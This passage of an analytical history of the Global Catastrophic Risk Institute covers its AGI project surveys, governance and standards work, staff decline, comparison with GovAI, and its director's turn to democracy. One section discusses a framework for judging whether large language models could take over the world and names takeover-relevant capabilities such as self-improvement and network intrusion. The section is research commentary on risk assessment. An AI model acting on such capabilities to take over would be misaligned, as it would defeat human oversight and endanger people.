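| Based in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
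| Based in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Small (about five staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

The 2020 survey listed 28 more projects in private corporations than the 2017 survey, but 21 of those had been missed in 2017. The recorded share of projects with open code fell from 56 to 46 percent entirely because the second search was wider; the actual share did not change. The 2017 methods would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017. The real changes were a modest rise in corporate projects and a fall in academic ones, mostly because the academic projects' leaders retired or moved to other work.

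Fitzgerald and colleagues found 18 projects with dedicated safety work, 12 that acknowledged safety concerns and 4 that dismissed them. The other 38 had published nothing clear about safety. This suggests widespread neglect, though some of those projects may have worked on safety without announcing it. The projects' stated goals are also unreliable evidence, since only three named profit as a goal although 45 belonged to companies.

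Some of the findings went against common fears. Many of the projects shared staff or parent organisations, although scholars had often imagined rival groups racing to build AGI first. Six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner also involved the United States. Nine projects had military connections, mostly funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in public sources that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that such sources would not reveal a secret programme.

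The count of 72 reached a wider audience than most of GCRI's work. The trade publication Fierce Electronics reported it, and by 2022 it appeared in Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*.

The survey is now out of date as a description of the field. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out work on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, unless a project said it was trying to build AGI, because there was too much of it to survey and experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. The large language models that have since made AGI a public concern came from deep learning. Two of the four largest projects in the survey, DeepMind and OpenAI, became leaders in building these models, while Anthropic, another leader, was not founded until 2021. Fitzgerald and colleagues also suggested that a few large projects might account for most of the progress, which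 has held up better than their long list of small projects.

### Who can influence an AI company?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, GCRI describes its AI work as mainly about society and governance. The surveys found that companies had most of the projects and governments ran few, which gave GCRI a reason to concentrate on companies. In *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2021), Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum examined how nine kinds of actor could influence a company's AI work: managers, workers, investors, business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments. According to GCRI, the best results often come when several of them act together.

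The list is so long because a company may profit from releasing an AI system that puts other people at risk, and a manager who objects may not prevail alone. Workers can press for change from inside the company, and governments can regulate it. The public can also put pressure on companies. Baum (2026) says that opposition to data centers in the United States, which came after the 2021 paper, is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models.

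Outsiders first need to know what a company is doing, so Cihon, Schuett, Baum and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp studied certification, in which someone attests that an AI system, a developer or an employee meets a standard. They found seven programmes, some active and some only proposed. Certification can reward careful companies by helping customers tell them from careless ones, but only if the standard covers the dangers that matter.

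De Neufville and Baum addressed rivalry in a review of collective action, or how groups cooperate when each has a reason not to. Every developer might be safer if all of them slowed down, yet each may fear losing to the others if it slows down alone. The review drew on the social science of such problems, which earlier writing about AI races had mostly ignored. The survey's evidence of shared staff and joint projects gave some hope, since groups that deal with each other closely often find it easier to cooperate.

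GCRI's work on ethics challenged an assumption in its own risk models. The 2017 paper with Yampolskiy treated an AI as safe if people approved of its values. In 2021, Baum and Andrea Owe, an ethicist at GCRI, argued that AI ethics gives too little weight to nonhumans, and criticised slogans such as "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI". They thought an advanced AI that served only human wishes could be catastrophic for other beings. Baum presented this argument at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in February 2022, in a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI". He had also questioned plans to align AI with the combined values of society, because someone must decide who belongs to society. He later warned that people could manipulate the result much as they manipulate votes.

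### Standards and officials

GCRI also tried to get its concerns into official documents. In 2020 it approached the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards.

GCRI's largest effort concerned the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. Barrett wanted the framework to deal properly with catastrophic risk. He began this work in early 2021 with money from Irlam, then continued it with other funding through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By 2022 several organisations had joined the effort, and GCRI described its own role as support.

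Baum and Owe meanwhile joined the IEEE working group for P2863, a recommended practice for how organisations govern their AI. They asked the group to cover catastrophic risks, nonhumans and environmental issues, the last two reflecting Owe's research. In 2022 GCRI answered a White House request for comments on the national plan for AI research.

These activities show that GCRI had access, but not that it had influence. GCRI called Barrett's early work on the framework successful and said it led to further funding for him. Its reports for 2021 and 2022 describe what its people wanted from NIST and IEEE but do not identify any wording they secured. Berkeley and the other organisations involved would also deserve part of any credit for how the NIST framework treats catastrophic risk.

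GCRI hesitated to talk to officials about AGI because a government might respond by regulating the technology, or by starting to build it without adequate safeguards. The surveys had found no large government projects, so a warning could conceivably have helped to create one. Baum had already called publicly for a concerted policy response in a 2018 commentary, "Preventing an AI Apocalypse", which is listed on Project Syndicate's *Seth Baum* page.

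In 2021 GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people about the dilemma. Their answers depended on how they expected AGI to develop and how they thought governments tend to behave. GCRI reached no conclusion it was willing to publish, and its report for 2022 does not return to the subject. The question matters much less now because governments already know that companies are trying to build AGI.

### Could a large language model take over?

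The models of 2016 and 2017 dealt with hypothetical machines, but by 2024 people were asking whether real ones might soon take over. In *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models*, published that July, Baum set out a seven-part framework for judging whether a language model could take over the world. He found that the language models of the time fell short on all seven parts, which makes his conclusion more robust than if it had depended on a single test. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* recommends monitoring future models against the same criteria.

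In April 2025 Baum followed the paper with a commentary on the sharp disagreement among experts. He was sceptical of imminent danger partly because of the "bags of heuristics" theory that a language model relies on many separate rules of thumb, without any coherent understanding. Doubts about deep learning had already come up in GCRI's work in 2020, when Baum reviewed a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that human-level language would require a new kind of AI.

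Even if the theory is right, a large enough collection of rules of thumb could make a model very capable at particular tasks, including some that bear directly on takeover. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. These are the skills of the "self-improvement specialist" in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Models have also become much better at breaking into computer networks. None of this proves that a model could take over, but the 2024 result cannot be applied to the models of late 2026 without repeating the seven-part assessment.

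In mid-2026, Baum thought an imminent AI takeover was unlikely but found the uncertainty worrying. In an April 2026 commentary, he described mixed progress on AI over the previous year and proposed a strategy suited to difficult US politics. In July he wrote about recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the US government's response.

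## Why did GCRI shrink, and how does it judge its own course?

GCRI's core staff, not counting fellows, advisers or outside co-authors, never had more than five members. It reached that size in 2021, when Andrea Owe joined Baum, Barrett, Robert de Neufville and McKenna Fitzgerald. By the end of 2024 only Baum was left.

De Neufville, a political scientist who had worked with GCRI since 2013, left first, in December 2021. Fitzgerald, who had joined in 2020 as a project manager and research assistant and had led the second survey of AGI projects, then became deputy director. Owe had joined as an intern in 2018 while studying for a master's degree in philosophy. She and Fitzgerald left within about a month of each other, around the end of 2022. In January 2023 GCRI said in a published statement that its remaining staff, the two founders, were white men from very similar backgrounds, and that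 it was not happy about this.

Barrett left his post as GCRI's director of research in late 2024 to become a senior technical adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for much of GCRI's early research. He could not hold both jobs, so GCRI made him a senior adviser.

GCRI did not replace any of the four. When de Neufville left, GCRI planned to "let the dust settle" before hiring anyone. A year later, although it knew Owe was leaving, it still was not looking for money to enlarge the team. People leave every small organisation, so the decision not to hire explains GCRI's shrinking at least as much as the departures do.

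### The plan to speak to the public

De Neufville had been GCRI's director of communications. Two months after he left, Russia invaded Ukraine, and GCRI began to think it should communicate much more.

GCRI started 2022 with a list of research projects. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it used social media to post analyses of the risk of nuclear escalation and talked to journalists about them. Baum wrote an article for BBC Future on how to evaluate the risk of nuclear war. Extreme weather that summer and the collapse of FTX in the autumn put other topics GCRI works on in the news. GCRI concluded that very few people in the field were explaining such events to the public or suggesting what to do about them.

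GCRI seemed well suited to public outreach because it worked on all the global catastrophic risks. It could comment on a war one month and a heatwave the next, whereas a specialist would have to wait for a crisis in its own field. GCRI had struggled to fund such broad research, but its breadth might be an advantage in public debate. GCRI also considered the drawbacks of a more public profile, including online harassment. It made no final decision, but expected outreach to become a much larger part of its work from 2023.

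Two of GCRI's four team members left just as that was due to begin. GCRI described 2023 as a relatively quiet year of "learning and transition". Its output included a report on policies that address many catastrophic risks at once and a paper on how public health agencies could prepare for nuclear winter. "Public scholarship" became one of five themes for the people it advised that year. GCRI's account of 2024 listed its work under research and support for the field, with no heading for outreach.

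In February and March 2026, Baum published commentaries on the danger of nuclear escalation in Ukraine and on the Iran war, which he connected to nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. These commentaries are close to what GCRI had in mind in 2022, though they came more than three years later and from a much smaller institute.

### Baum's own verdict

In the letter that opens the 2024 annual report, Baum pointed out that even five people was a small team for an organisation that had been active for a decade, and wrote, "I take full responsibility for this." He also blamed a "siloed environment" in which people were more interested in work on particular risks than in GCRI's cross-risk agenda, but he thought GCRI could still have done a lot differently.

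GCRI had considered disbanding, but Baum decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that works on all the risks together, for much the same reasons as when he helped found GCRI. He added that a very small organisation can change direction quickly. He did not guarantee that carrying on would succeed.

These are good reasons for someone to do cross-risk work, but they don't show that an institute with one staff member can do it. Even when it had more people, GCRI said in its plans for 2019 that it hoped to work on all the risks but could manage only some of them.

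GCRI's five publications in 2024 are better evidence that it can be useful even when tiny. They covered the origin of COVID-19, climate change, the value of diversity, and two questions about AI. GCRI had two people for most of that year, but it covered a wider range of subjects than in 2021, when it had five people and published only on AI. Partners can make up for some of the missing staff, at least on single projects. For the COVID-19 report, GCRI and another organisation, Nemesys Insights, ran a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists.

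Baum was less specific about what went wrong. He wrote that he had spent much of 2024 preparing GCRI to be more successful, including doing "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago." He did not list them, but expected much of the work to become visible in 2025. GCRI has since moved to a new website, gcri.org, and Baum has started a series of articles on democracy.

### A divided field, or missed chances?

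The preference for single risks explains why GCRI could not pay for its integrated assessment, but not why it stayed small while it worked mainly on AI. From 2019 it focused mostly on one risk, which is supposedly rewarded in a divided field, and a donor funded that work year after year.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in London, did grow by doing such work. It started around 2016, about five years after GCRI, when the idea that AI would soon transform the world was still speculative. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40 during 2025, including people in visiting positions. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost double its 2024 spending and about thirty times GCRI's largest annual budget.

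Among other subjects, GovAI studies how AI companies manage risk and how outsiders could check on them, which GCRI had covered in its papers on corporate governance and certification. Jonas Schuett, who wrote both papers with Baum and others, now leads GovAI's risk management team under the name Jonas Freund. GCRI had therefore found a promising subject and a capable collaborator early, but GovAI built the team.

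The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) fund GovAI and had also contributed smaller sums to GCRI's work. GCRI's main backer could not have paid for growth on this scale, since GovAI's spending in 2025 was nearly four times the total assets of Irlam's foundation.

Unlike GCRI, GovAI works only on AI. It was based in Oxford until April 2025, when it moved to an office in central London, while GCRI has always worked remotely. GovAI also recruits from its own training programmes. In 2025 it supported 15 research scholars in one-year posts and offered several former scholars longer-term jobs. GCRI hired Owe after an internship and contract work, but it usually wrote papers with outside collaborators who did not join the organisation.

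GovAI's success partly supports Baum's complaint about a divided field, because GovAI is a specialist organisation and it received the funding. But its success also shows that funders would pay for a large team to work on AI governance, so the division of the field cannot account for the size of GCRI's own AI programme. Timing probably mattered. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, GCRI was considering a move from research to public engagement and was not trying to expand. Interest in AI governance then rose sharply. That is easy to see in hindsight, and a larger AI team might have left GCRI with even less time for the other risks. Still, GCRI's own choices, which Baum admits could have been different, explain more about the years after 2021 than the divided field does.

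### What GCRI did for other people

GCRI also tried to help newcomers. Each year from 2019 to 2024 it invited anyone interested in global catastrophic risk to get in touch, and asked only for a short email. Baum and his colleagues talked with those who wrote, gave them advice and introduced some of them to others in the field. Its fellowships, which began in 2021, recognise people who have worked with GCRI on a project.

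| Year | Inquiries | People GCRI spoke to | Introductions | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 73 | 54 | 22 | 4 |
| 2024 | not given | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The programme peaked in the same year as GCRI's staff numbers. Fitzgerald was central to running it in 2021, so her departure probably contributed to the later decline, but its numbers had already fallen in 2022, while she was still there. GCRI made about seven introductions for every ten people it spoke to in 2024, up from about five in 2021 and four in 2022.

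The programme also supplied GCRI with collaborators in 2021. Eight of its twelve fellows that year had taken part in the 2021 programme, and two more had taken part earlier. Participants came from 24 countries in 2021 and 26 in 2022. Two of the three fellows in 2023 worked at new organisations in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world. This reach is valuable in a field where authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60 percent of publications.

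It is harder to tell how much the advice changed anyone's career, because there is no record of what GCRI's advisees did next. Six participants gave testimonials in 2021, but people who were pleased with a programme are the most likely to write one. GovAI, which tracks its former fellows, reports that about 60 percent have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But its fellowships involve three months of full-time supervised research, and it had 18,000 applications in 2025. GCRI's advice was cheaper and far more open, so it could have been worth the effort even with a lower success rate.

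### How others see GCRI

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) measured the field's publications. They searched a large open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cite many of the same works and removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as illnesses that threaten a patient's existence. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups, on subjects including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

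Baum and David Denkenberger had published more documents than any other authors. Baum was the dominant author in the group on the field's foundations, which covers definitions, methods and the ethics of the long-term future. Jehn and colleagues name GCRI, despite its small size, as one of four key institutions, along with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute.

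The search may slightly overcount GCRI's papers. It covered the full text of documents where available, so a paper could match "global catastrophic risk" just because the institute's name appeared in its author's address. Jehn and colleagues also warn that the most prolific authors are not necessarily the most influential. Based on citations and the database's relevance scores, they rank Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential.

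Their review supports Baum's view of what the field lacks. They recommend more work connecting the separate groups, and they cite his 2023 paper on natural risks among the criticisms of an older habit of assessing each hazard alone. Yearly output in the field grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and the field became more open to GCRI's original idea while GCRI was shrinking.

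Individual papers have also drawn praise. Beard and colleagues, whose methods Baum had questioned in 2020, called his reply a "very valuable contribution" to the literature. Such praise concerns the quality of the research and does not show whether GCRI has made any catastrophe less likely, which is what it was founded to do.

### Baum's turn to democracy

Since April 2025 Baum has written mainly about democracy in the United States. He worried that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had increased both the risk of catastrophe and the risk that the country would stop being a democracy. As he read more political science, he came to think that many of the problems dated from around the 1970s, when American political culture became more individualistic and more tolerant of inequality, and people took less part in civic life.

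The first article in the series is about that decline in participation and Baum's "own uncomfortable role" in it. Later articles cover how governments make decisions, how wealthy interests block policies, and how citizens organise to gain political power. In one, from January 2026, he discusses research finding that many Americans already regard the status quo as catastrophic. Warnings about a future disaster may mean little to those people. In another, he proposes "democratic welfarism" to follow the market-oriented politics of recent decades.

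He has also continued the older kind of research. In August 2026 he and four co-authors with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a report on militaries and catastrophic risk. It covers the use of force as well as the technologies militaries develop, their effects on the environment, their activities in space and their role in managing disasters.

In a letter on his website in July 2026, Baum criticised his own profession. Risk experts usually give officials technical advice that is meant to be politically neutral. Baum still thinks such advice has often been valuable, but he argued that giving it straight to officials leaves ordinary citizens out of the decision and does not build the organised public support needed to resist when officials go wrong. He concluded that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline of democracy. GCRI's contacts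 with nuclear officials, his proudest achievement in 2015, were work of this kind.

Others had already called the field undemocratic. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, urges researchers to be open about their moral assumptions and to let a wider public help judge the risks. Baum is more concerned with power, and wants experts to help citizens organise, campaign for policies and elect better politicians.

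He gives three main examples of citizens' success. In the 1980s, Americans across the country campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He believes their campaign helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate campaigners failed while they relied on insiders, then succeeded once they involved the grassroots. The third example is the current opposition to data centers.

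The examples make it plausible that public pressure works, but they are weaker evidence that it works better than expert advice. Both were at work in the 1980s, and the scientists whose nuclear winter research influenced Gorbachev deserve some of the credit that Baum gives to the movement. Climate campaigners changed their strategy in the 2010s, but other things changed too, including the price of solar power. People who object to a data center may be worried about their electricity bills or water supply, and their campaign could slow AI down without making it safer.

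The strongest objection to giving citizens more influence over these risks is that they may use it to block a measure that would help. Baum himself supplies an example. He regards public opposition to nuclear power as harmful and thinks it rests on misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources. Global catastrophes are especially easy to misjudge, because hardly anyone has experienced one. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons take a related doubt much further. They start from John Rawls's idea that a just society is one whose rules people would choose without knowing their own place in it. They argue that such people would care greatly about avoiding extinction and, since it is doubtful that democracy always minimises that risk, would have reason not to insist on equal political rights.

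Democracy sometimes fails, but another system would not necessarily do better. The Effective Altruism Forum post *democratic resilience* points to evidence that more participatory societies tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions, and that democracies have generally handled recent crises better than other states. But recovering from an eruption is different from preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, so this evidence does not settle which system would do better.

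Baum answers that the results depend on what citizens fight for, and that experts can inform citizens. This meets part of the objection, but experts remain important because someone has to judge that the campaign against nuclear weapons was wise and the one against nuclear power was not. Baum makes that judgement as a risk analyst. His proposal changes whom experts advise more than it reduces the need for them. It also requires them to persuade large numbers of people, and GCRI had found in 2022 that too few people in its field were trying to do that.

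Political work could also be awkward for GCRI in practice. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, GCRI considered how people in its field should deal with party politics and decided it was important to remain nonpartisan. Baum now calls the Trump administration "a major problem" and wants citizens to elect better politicians. GCRI operates under a registered charity, and American charities may not campaign for or against candidates. It can study how citizens organise and publish what it learns, but other groups would have to do the election work.
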